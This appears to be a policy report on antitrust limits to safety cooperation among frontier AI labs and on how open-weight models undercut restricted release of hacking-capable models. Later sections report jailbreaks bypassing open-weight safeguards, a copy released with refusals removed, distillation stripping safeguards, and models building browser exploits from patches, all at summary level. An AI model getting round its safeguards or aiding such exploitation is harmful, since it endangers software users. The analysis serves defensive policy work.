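*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the two main tests courts use to judge agreements. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal "per se", or automatically, because they almost always harm customers. A company in a per se case cannot defend itself by explaining why the agreement was a good idea. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the ways an agreement helps competition against the ways it harms it.

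Both tests require an agreement. A lab that decides on its own to hold back a model does not break Section 1, even if a rival later does the same for its own reasons. But an agreement does not have to be a written contract. In criminal cases, the Justice Department regards the agreement itself as the offence, whether or not anyone carried it out.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce antitrust law, though only the department can bring criminal charges. State attorneys general, businesses and individuals, including a lab's subscribers, can also sue. Businesses and individuals bring most antitrust cases and can normally collect three times their losses if they win.

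### Why a joint delay is riskier than a warning

When one lab warns another about a jailbreak, both models stay on sale and the second lab's model may become safer. If the two labs instead agree to give software maintainers the 24-week head start that Landolt and colleagues calculated, the public cannot buy either model for 24 weeks. A court could easily call this a restriction of output.

A safety motive might not make an agreement between rival labs lawful. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026)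 thinks this ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing other public benefits against a loss of competition. If so, labs that agreed to delay their models would have to show that the delay improved competition, not just that it prevented cyberattacks.

The labs could still argue against the per se rule, because courts sometimes decline to apply it to an unfamiliar type of arrangement, or in an industry that could not offer its product without some cooperation. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. A joint safety delay is certainly unfamiliar, but AI labs can evidently sell models without agreeing on release dates.

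The legal risk of a pause depends largely on how the labs arrange it. Felstead applies the law to four versions of a scheme in which several developers stop similar work after one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. If each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure, there is little legal risk. If they sign a contract to pause together, there is a considerable risk that a court will condemn it automatically. In the third version, all the developers use the same outside auditor, and each promises to pause if anyone's model fails the audit. This may still look like an agreement to restrict output, though an independent auditor with objective tests would help the labs argue for the rule of reason. If the law itself requires a pause, developers who obey it do not violate antitrust law.

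The shared-auditor version is relevant to the standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are planning. The body would probably face less legal risk if a failed test held back only the model that failed. Holding back the other labs' models as well would protect defenders better because a rival could not fill the gap, but it would carry more legal risk for the same reason.

After Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in AI development, Felstead (2026) returned to the subject in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* and warned that antitrust law might prevent such a pause.

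### What the 2015 cybersecurity law protects

Under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, private companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange a "cyber threat indicator" or a defensive measure for cybersecurity purposes. They may also help each other prevent, investigate or limit an attack. The protection applies only if the exchange helps deal with a threat to a computer system or the data on it.

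The act's protections were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them. In July they still seemed secure enough that *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, mentioned existing laws that let companies share information about cyber threats. A House draft described in *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) would have extended the act through the 2035 fiscal year. A lab that wanted to rely on the act in December 2026 would first have to confirm that Congress had renewed it in time.

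Even when it is in force, the act gives little protection to labs that share information about what a model can do. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that the act focuses on traditional cybersecurity and does not cover the risks that AI models themselves pose. The act's wording supports this reading, because a lab that tells a rival its next model can find zero-days unaided is describing a product that nobody has yet used to attack a computer. Jailbreaks are a harder case. Criminals might use one to write an exploit, so a lawyer could argue that sharing it helps to prevent an attack, but the argument is less certain than it would be for a list of internet addresses that criminals are using.

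### Withdrawn guidance and slow alternatives

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. One covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20 per cent. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that the safety zones would have helped the frontier labs, which are few and large, but the guidelines also explained how officials would analyse an unusual collaboration.

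In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on a replacement. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, wanted safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University asked for clearer guidance on common standards and safety testing. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asked the agencies to restore a safety zone for information sharing that they first wrote for healthcare in 1996. The agencies were still revising their guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Just Security found in August that the agencies had issued nothing on AI security.

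The two agencies have issued narrower guidance before. In 2014, they found that lawyers were advising some companies not to share information about cyber threats with competitors. They responded with a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". The statement did not remove all the doubt, and Congress passed the 2015 act 20 months later.

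A lab can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which officials explain how they would probably respond to a plan. The reply often takes months, so the process is too slow for dealing with a jailbreak that criminals are already using, but it could work for a vetting standard the labs expect to keep for years.

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research contracts by the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their project can also limit any damages they owe to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. The labs could use this law to develop hacking tests together. It would not protect an agreement to delay a product, because it excludes agreements that restrict how the partners market or distribute what they make.

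### Six exchanges, from safest to riskiest

The table applies these rules to six things rival labs might share or agree on. The ratings are matters of judgement, since no court appears to have ruled on any such exchange between AI labs.

| Exchange | Antitrust risk | Main reason | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker's account pattern | Very low | It helps the recipient recognise a criminal and reveals nothing about either lab's plans | Agreeing that no lab will serve a particular customer |
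| A jailbreak sample | Low | The recipient can use it to fix its own model | Including details of products that are not yet on sale |
| A capability test score | Low for a model on sale, medium for an unreleased one | An unreleased model's score tells a rival what it will soon have to compete with | Sending it to the people who plan launches or set prices |
| A common vetting standard | Medium | The labs agree on who may buy a product, though clear criteria can also benefit customers | Setting a common fee, or criteria that small firms cannot meet |
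| A planned release date | High | It lets a rival adjust its own launch | Receiving the rival's date in return |
| A promise not to release before a rival does | Very high | It directly restricts output, so a court may condemn it automatically | Extending the promise to more labs, so that customers have fewer alternatives |

A lab might warn its rivals about an attacker's account pattern, such as network addresses, payment details and habits of use. If the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is still in force, it probably covers such a warning when the attacker is using the model to break into computer systems. Each lab can then decide whether to close the matching accounts. If the labs agree to close them together, they may be organising a boycott, even if each would have closed them on its own.

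The risk of sharing a test score depends on who receives it and why. A safety team can use the score to check whether its own model has the same ability, but a sales team could use it to decide whether to bring a launch forward or cut prices. Felstead warns that merely letting a competitor test an unreleased model might reveal commercially sensitive information. Labs can reduce this risk by keeping the results within their safety teams, or by giving them to an outside body that publishes only what others need to know.

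The labs could probably defend a common vetting rule requiring applicants to prove their identity and show evidence of security work, especially if they published the rule and allowed appeals. Sharing a list of refused applicants would be riskier, because a researcher shut out of every lab's programme would have a much stronger legal complaint than one refused by a single lab.

Release dates are riskier because labs compete on them. If OpenAI learns that Anthropic will launch a model in March, it can stop rushing to launch its own in February. Customers may then wait an extra month even though neither company promised anything. Felstead lists projected release dates among the information that can weaken competition even without a formal agreement. A lab can reduce the risk by announcing a date publicly, since customers can then use the information too.

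A promise not to release first is also badly designed, because if both labs keep it, neither can ever release its model. They would need to agree on a date or a condition that ends the wait, such as the release of a patch, and either would make the agreement look more like a joint decision about when to sell. One lab could achieve some of the same benefit without any agreement by announcing that it would always give maintainers 12 weeks before release, but it would lose sales to any rival that did not wait.

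### The European position

The European Union also prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, under Article 101 of its main treaty. Unlike the American per se rule, Article 101 in principle lets a company defend any agreement by showing that the agreement improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition in the market. A company would find it very hard to show this for an agreement to hold back products. A 2023 regulation exempts some joint research in advance, but does not protect research partners who agree to limit their output or sales.

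Under EU competition law, companies normally judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions for an exemption. Constantin (2026) observes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has nobody the labs could ask for a waiver. The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions, but this does not bind the courts. An American waiver would not bind the Commission, so labs that had one could still face a European case for jointly delaying a worldwide release.

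### The September lawsuit

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged the labs to cooperate in slowing AI development so that safety measures could keep up. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), which makes Grok, publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies in a federal court in California.

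According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that an agreement to progress more slowly makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent all paid subscribers in the United States. Huamani (2026), in a longer version of the story, adds that they object to "collective restraint", but not to a company slowing down by itself. They trace the alleged plan to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

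*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* rely on the companies' public statements. Those statements are easy to prove, but the plaintiffs still have to show that they amount to an agreement. Executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything, and rivals are generally free to lobby the government together. Anthropic and OpenAI both went on to release stronger models in November, so the plaintiffs may also struggle to show that anyone slowed down or that subscribers lost anything.

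As of 20 September, the case was only a complaint, and the court had not decided whether it could go ahead. The suit shows that discussing restraint in public can quickly lead to legal costs, even if the companies eventually win.

#### Amodei's waiver and Altman's reply

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, writing that it would help if the American government mediated talks between the labs "or at least" enabled them. To enable them, officials would not have to take part, only "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal safety requirements but did not think it needed to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting work. Stan reports that both remarks are now in the lawsuit.

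Altman and Amodei may both be right, because they were partly talking about different things. Constantin reports that Altman promised to match a commitment Anthropic had made about evaluators. OpenAI can hire an outside evaluator without anyone's permission. Talks about how fast each company should develop its models are much closer to what antitrust law prohibits, so Amodei had good reason to want protection before holding them.

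A waiver from the Justice Department or the FTC would have only partly protected the labs from antitrust claims. The agencies can promise not to sue, but that does not stop subscribers from suing, as the September plaintiffs did, or prevent claims under state law. Congress would have to provide protection from those.

### The proposed exemption

Banks, a Republican, and the Democratic senator Adam Schiff had already sponsored a bill on how antitrust law applies to sharing information about AI risks. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists it as introduced in the Senate on 23 July. Representative Bob Latta had offered an earlier version in June, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had also secured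 a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill at one stage. In November, the Chamber of Commerce was still asking experts whether the labs needed an exemption.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information in good faith about certain serious risks, including the risk that AI will substantially help someone develop or use an offensive cyber weapon. Companies could also agree to delay or limit a model's release to reduce such a risk. Before doing so, they would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction.

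The bill would give the labs only partial immunity. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did had any other purpose. The department could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the overall risk, for instance by keeping a useful tool from defenders. The bill's supporters include Google and Health-ISAC, a group that healthcare organisations use to share information about threats, according to a summary by Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026).

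The protection for delays has gaps. The labs would need to notify the department but not wait for its approval, and the bill sets no maximum length for a delay. Its explicit warning against price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets applies to the clause on sharing information but not to the one on delays. Labs would still find such abuses hard to defend, because they would have to act only for security. But the notices would be secret, and a customer who didn't know about an agreement would find it hard to sue.

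### A real obstacle or an excuse?

The best evidence that antitrust law deters the labs from cooperating concerns adversarial distillation, in which a competitor trains its model on another lab's outputs. If the competitor spreads its requests across several labs, no single lab can see the whole campaign. Just Security quotes Meserole telling Congress that the Forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". All six members would benefit from stopping it, so lack of interest is an unlikely explanation.

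Just Security also reports that employees of leading labs often say in private that company lawyers discourage them from working with rivals. The article discloses that its authors' organisation, the Law Reform Institute, developed an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors of the Senate bill, so the organisation has an interest in the outcome. Private remarks are also hard to check. But the account is plausible, because a lawyer is more likely to be blamed for approving a harmful exchange than for a warning that the company never sent.

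Sceptics think the labs are using safety to escape competition. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", or building barriers against competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article says the companies wanted a broad exemption, whereas Amodei had publicly asked for a narrow one.

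An agreed slowdown would benefit the companies, because they could spend less on training new models while they continued to sell the old ones. This is a good reason not to let them write their own exemption from competition law, though it does not prove that they are insincere.

The labs have also done a lot together without an antitrust waiver. They exchange jailbreaks under legal safeguards that the Forum arranged, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models and issued a joint statement on weaknesses in cryptography. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. The labs could probably agree on what "hardened" means or publish how many warnings they exchange without much legal danger, so antitrust law is a poor explanation when they don't.

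The Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked experts whether the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or give it special protection. In their answers in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred government regulation because the leading developers had already shown they lacked the right incentives. At least one was open to an exemption and thought that explicit coordination without either an exemption or guidance would start a "slippery slope". The Chamber did not publish a count or name the experts beside their answers, so the answers are more useful as a collection of arguments than as a poll.

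Their preference for guidance makes sense for warnings, test results and vetting standards, which courts would probably allow anyway. A clear statement from the agencies would give cautious lawyers a reason to approve them. Guidance would help much less with a joint delay, where antitrust law is an obstacle even for labs that sincerely want to wait, because subscribers could still sue and a judge might rule the agreement automatically illegal.

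Competition law is probably not the only obstacle to coordination. Just Security gives the example of several labs that want to let the government test their models for longer than 30 days. A lab that did this alone would lose time to its rivals, but arranging it with them would risk a lawsuit. An exemption would remove the legal risk, but each lab would still be tempted to leave the arrangement early. If Congress passed the Senate bill and no lab ever notified the Justice Department of a delay, the sceptics would have a much stronger case. However, the bill would keep the notices secret, so the public could not use them to check whether any lab had reported a delay.

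## How much do open-weight models weaken restricted release?

A legal exemption might let Anthropic and OpenAI hold back a model together, but Z.ai or Moonshot AI could still publish the weights of an equally capable one for anyone to download. The head start that a restricted release gives defenders therefore depends on the lag between a closed model reaching some level of hacking ability and an open-weight model matching it.

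### How long is the lag?

*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026) compared models on a cybersecurity version of the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index. The best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), that placed it between two closed OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Mythos Preview, also from April, scored 165. Some scores rest on only a few tests, so a gap of two or three points means little.

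The six to seven months run from those spring releases to October, but attackers did not have to wait that long. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later, less than six months after GPT-5.4 came out. Defenders should plan around this shorter interval, because anyone can get the capability once the weights are published.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that open-weight models trail publicly available closed models by about three months in general capability. He used scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale, and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open one. On 3 December, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days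 when Moonshot published the weights in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Part of the difference between the two estimates is probably real. Epoch's estimate of the lag in general capability was also lower than its cyber estimate. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January. The lag varies with the task, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months for interpreting photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

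The estimates also cover different models. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Lee and Barry's comparison, and its general score does not measure hacking ability, so the cyber lag in December could be shorter than six months. Raschka counts only publicly available closed models, which leaves out Mythos Preview. A defender's head start begins when the first trusted partner gets a model, so leaving out restricted models makes that head start look shorter than it is.

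Government testers found a similar lag in the summer. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but on simulated networks it only matched a model from nearly seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI (2026) also found GLM-5.2 as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

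How far open-weight models lag also depends on whether the measure is their best attempt or their average. In July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network. It finished one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to finish any. On average it reached step 17, about as far as Opus 4.6 from February, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. An attacker who can make ten attempts needs only one to work, so the three-month lag may be more relevant than the average against a weakly defended network.

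### Open-weight models on real software

By August, GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up in finding flaws but not in exploiting them. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, and *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4 per cent, while *a year to fix security*, by the programmer jyn, lists 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100 per cent for Astra.

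Z.ai reached this level partly by concentrating on finding vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained GLM-5.3 for this by letting it practise in controlled environments. A developer that is months behind overall can evidently catch up much sooner in one dangerous skill.

Z.ai also ran GLM-5.3 on real software and reported 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. These are the company's own figures, but outside tests also indicate that the model is capable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in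 tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular had found for an openly available model. It still trailed the leading closed models.

An open-source project often publishes a fix in its source code before the update reaches users. In the meantime, anyone can compare the old code with the new, work out the flaw and attack people who do not yet have the update. Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 Firefox fixes at this stage, and it built working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). A victim would have had to click only once. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, stress that this was a controlled test, but Firefox has more than 200 million users.

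Anthropic had run a similar test when Mythos Preview was its most capable model. Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches and from 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. The experiments differ too much to show which model is better, but they do show that this work, which used to require scarce specialists, no longer requires access to a restricted model.

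Restricted release has a weakness no matter who gets the model. When a trusted partner uses Mythos to find a flaw in open-source software and the maintainers fix it, the published fix shows everyone where the flaw was. Until users install the patch, each fix from Project Glasswing could help someone running GLM-5.3 exploit the flaw.

Open-weight models can sometimes find the same flaws as a leading closed model without any such clue. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 did so in Anthropic's tests of the Fable 5 jailbreak. But Amazon's researchers had already set up the tasks, and choosing where to look in a large program is a big part of finding flaws.

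### Why safeguards do not survive the release of weights

A closed model's filters, monitoring and account checks run on the developer's servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets none of these protections, only the refusals that the developer trained into it. UK AISI notes that a person with the weights can often reverse that training easily.

Attackers do not have to remove the refusals themselves. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of the model, a group called DealignAI released a copy with the refusals removed. According to jyn, the group reports that its copy scored zero on a 320-item test of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The hardware to run the model at home costs roughly $5,000 to $15,000, which a small criminal gang and many hobbyists could afford.

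Even unmodified, open-weight models refuse little. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but others report similar results for similar models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the British and American testers from using it to develop exploits. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's requests, but asking again was enough to get past the refusals.

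Z.ai says it added several layers of protection to GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen list systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring can work well on Z.ai's own service, but a criminal can avoid them by downloading the model.

### Adversarial distillation

A company can also copy some of a closed model's ability through adversarial distillation, which means training its own model on the closed model's answers. The new model lacks most of the original's safeguards. It learns to refuse only if the answers include refusals, which the company can delete, and the original developer's filters and monitoring are separate systems that the answers do not contain.

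Restricted release makes it harder for a competitor to train its own model on a restricted model's answers, because the competitor cannot easily ask millions of questions of a model that only vetted customers can use. This protection is only partial, because hacking skill depends partly on general coding ability, which the competitor's model could learn from a publicly sold model's answers to ordinary programming questions.

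In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, fewer than many honest programmers would have, so a lab is more likely to notice a pattern across accounts than unusual use of a single one.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have shared evidence of distillation since April 2026. When one member passes on technical traces of a campaign, the others can search their own records for the same traces. The Forum has not said how many accounts its members have closed as a result. Meserole testified that the members had not discussed how to counter distillation, which suggests that each lab still decides alone what to do about a suspicious account.

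It is unclear how much of the open-weight models' progress comes from distillation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports a suggestion by the security company Graphistry that Z.ai may have distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not comment. Anthropic did not name Z.ai in its February accusation of distillation, and Z.ai later produced the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

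Z.ai co-founder Tang Jie instead attributed GLM-5.3's gains to further training on the same 743-billion-parameter base model, according to KrASIA. That could include distillation, which is training on another model's answers. But Axios also describes practice tasks in which a model tries to find flaws and a computer checks whether it succeeded. A model trained this way does not need a competitor's answers and can become better than the competitor, so GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is easier to explain by this kind of training than by distillation.

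If most of the progress comes from distillation, the labs could lengthen the lag by detecting more of the accounts used for it. But if Z.ai can reach the same level with its own practice tasks, even perfect detection would add only a little to defenders' head start.

### What does a delay buy?

The value of a head start depends on how many flaws maintainers can fix before it ends. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws in open-source software allows a rough estimate of their pace. Between 22 May and 2 November 2026, the number of patched flaws rose from 97 to 629, or by about 99 a month. The number of reported flaws still waiting for a patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458, averaging about 2,980. Maintainers therefore fixed about 3.3 per cent of the waiting flaws each month.

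Suppose that a lab reports a batch of flaws on the day trusted defenders get its new model, that maintainers keep fixing them at the same monthly rate *r*, and that attackers can exploit whatever is left once an open-weight model catches up after *L* months. Then:

share fixed in time = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*L*

With *r* at 0.033 and a lag of 6.5 months, maintainers fix about 20 per cent of the batch in time. If the lag halves to 3.25 months, they fix about 10 per cent.

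A patch protects only the machines on which it is installed. Landolt and colleagues assume that a patch takes nine weeks to reach every machine, so only flaws that maintainers fix at least nine weeks before the open-weight model arrives are patched everywhere in time. This makes a shorter lag much more damaging, since nine weeks is about a third of a 6.5-month lag but nearly two thirds of a 3.25-month lag.

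The table repeats the calculation for faster patching. The last row is based on Mozilla, which makes Firefox. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. The April total is about 14 times the earlier monthly rate.

| Share of waiting flaws fixed each month | Fixed within 6.5 months | Fixed within 3.25 months | Fixed and installed everywhere within 6.5 months | Fixed and installed everywhere within 3.25 months |
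|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% (the dashboard rate) | 20% | 10% | 14% | 4% |
| 6.6% (twice as fast) | 36% | 20% | 26% | 8% |
| 46% (14 times as fast) | 98% | 87% | 93% | 52% |

At the dashboard rate, most flaws are still open when the head start ends, whichever lag is right. Doubling the speed of patching offsets halving the lag if installation time is ignored, but not if it is included (8 per cent against 14). At the highest speed, about half the flaws can be made safe everywhere even within the short lag.

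The 46 per cent figure is optimistic. Mozilla has paid engineers, and it fixed more bugs partly because Mythos Preview found more of them. A project run by two volunteers could not work at that pace. The figure also assumes that a lab reports everything on the first day, but Anthropic had reported only about 13 per cent of its candidate flaws by November.

Other assumptions make the delay look less useful than it is. Maintainers probably fix the worst flaws first, so fixing 20 per cent of them may remove much more than 20 per cent of the danger. The dashboard counts only the patches Anthropic knows about. An attacker with an equally capable model would still have to find each remaining flaw before using it, and would probably miss some.

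The lag also limits how long a lab should hold back a model. A lag of 6.5 months, or about 28 weeks, is longer than the head start of 12 to 24 weeks that Landolt and colleagues favour. With a lag of 14 weeks, a lab that withheld its model for the full 24 weeks would keep it from customers for the last ten while attackers used an open-weight equivalent.

### Tests by Forum members before they publish weights

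The open-weight problem comes from members of the Forum as well as from China. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the best closed models at launch. Google releases its smaller Gemma models, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in 2025, and Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December 2026.

A developer that plans to publish weights has to test what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals and trained it further, because the developer can't add safeguards later. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss by deliberately training it to be as dangerous as possible. For hacking, it trained the model on capture-the-flag tasks. The retrained model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High threshold.

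OpenAI ran the same kind of test for biology, and the result was less reassuring. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of a leading closed OpenAI model on practical laboratory knowledge and that, according to the assessment, releasing it could add to the biological capabilities already available. OpenAI still published the weights, and because other open-weight models had performed about as well, it could argue that its own would add little.

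This argument is about marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do, and it gets easier to make with each open-weight release. By the time Amazon published Ergo, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher general score. If Kimi is also better at hacking, Ergo gives almost no "material uplift" under Amazon's own threshold. Every developer in a long series could reason correctly in this way, and attackers' tools would still improve with each release that added a little.

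Pre-release tests also have to anticipate who will use the model. Zhang suggests that developers specify an attacker's skills, money, organisation and time before testing. This would especially help with open-weight models, because a test that allows an attacker $1,000 and a weekend is poor evidence of what a gang could do with a year to improve its copy.

### What Chinese developers do before release

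Z.ai was much more cautious with GLM-5.3 than open-weight developers have usually been. It warned that the model was good at finding and exploiting flaws, held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and security firms including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab took part in the testing. Baptista and Chen quote a view that Chinese risk management for open-weight models is "becoming more sophisticated".

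The arrangement resembled the American labs' vetted access programmes, but Z.ai meant it to be temporary. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must be registered for as long as they use the most capable versions. Two weeks is enough time to discover that a model is dangerous, but at the dashboard rate, maintainers would fix only about 1.5 per cent of the waiting flaws in that time.

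Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it in the interval and published their first findings on 23 July, which gave defenders a few days' notice before the weights were due. In their report, they did not ask Moonshot to delay publishing the weights.

### The case for open weights in defence

An organisation that downloads a model can use it without sending its own source code to another company, and nobody can take the model away. The security firms that lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 overnight in June would still have had a model they had downloaded.

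Open-weight models are also cheap. UK AISI paid roughly $85 for a long attack simulation with Claude Opus 4.6, and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's model was much less capable, but a small team might accept a weaker scanner if the low price let it check its code after every change.

Z.ai argues against restricted access, saying that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. There is evidence that defenders want such tools. Graphistry told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work, and The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its own defence. Even Fasano and colleagues, who criticise the release of GLM-5.3, accept that it can help people secure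 their systems.

The argument that open-weight models help defenders is strongest for those whom the labs' programmes exclude or whose requests the closed models refuse. It is weaker as a claim that defenders gain more than attackers overall. Attackers get the same models on the same day, and a cheaper way of finding flaws does little for maintainers who already have thousands of reported flaws to fix.

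So far there is more evidence of attackers' interest in open-weight models than of great harm from them. A consultant at GuidePoint Security told Axios in June that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. In late October, a wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, which some called "Black October", led the AI researcher Nathan Lambert to reconsider his position. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that the cyber risks of AI had started to materialise, though he took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. The vulnerability disclosures do not show whether anyone found the flaws with an open-weight model or a closed one.

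### Is a short delay still worth having?

In *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, the security newsletter Risky Business agreed with the Five Eyes governments that it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking tools from malicious people. On this view, withholding a model mainly inconveniences defenders.

This argument is convincing for abilities that open-weight models already have. By September there was little point in keeping GLM-5.3's level of bug-finding from the public. But in October, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 171 on Epoch's cyber index, 11 points above GLM-5.3, a larger lead than Mythos Preview had over it. Each new closed model starts with a new lead over open-weight models, so a lab can let an old restriction lapse and still have a good reason to restrict its newest model.

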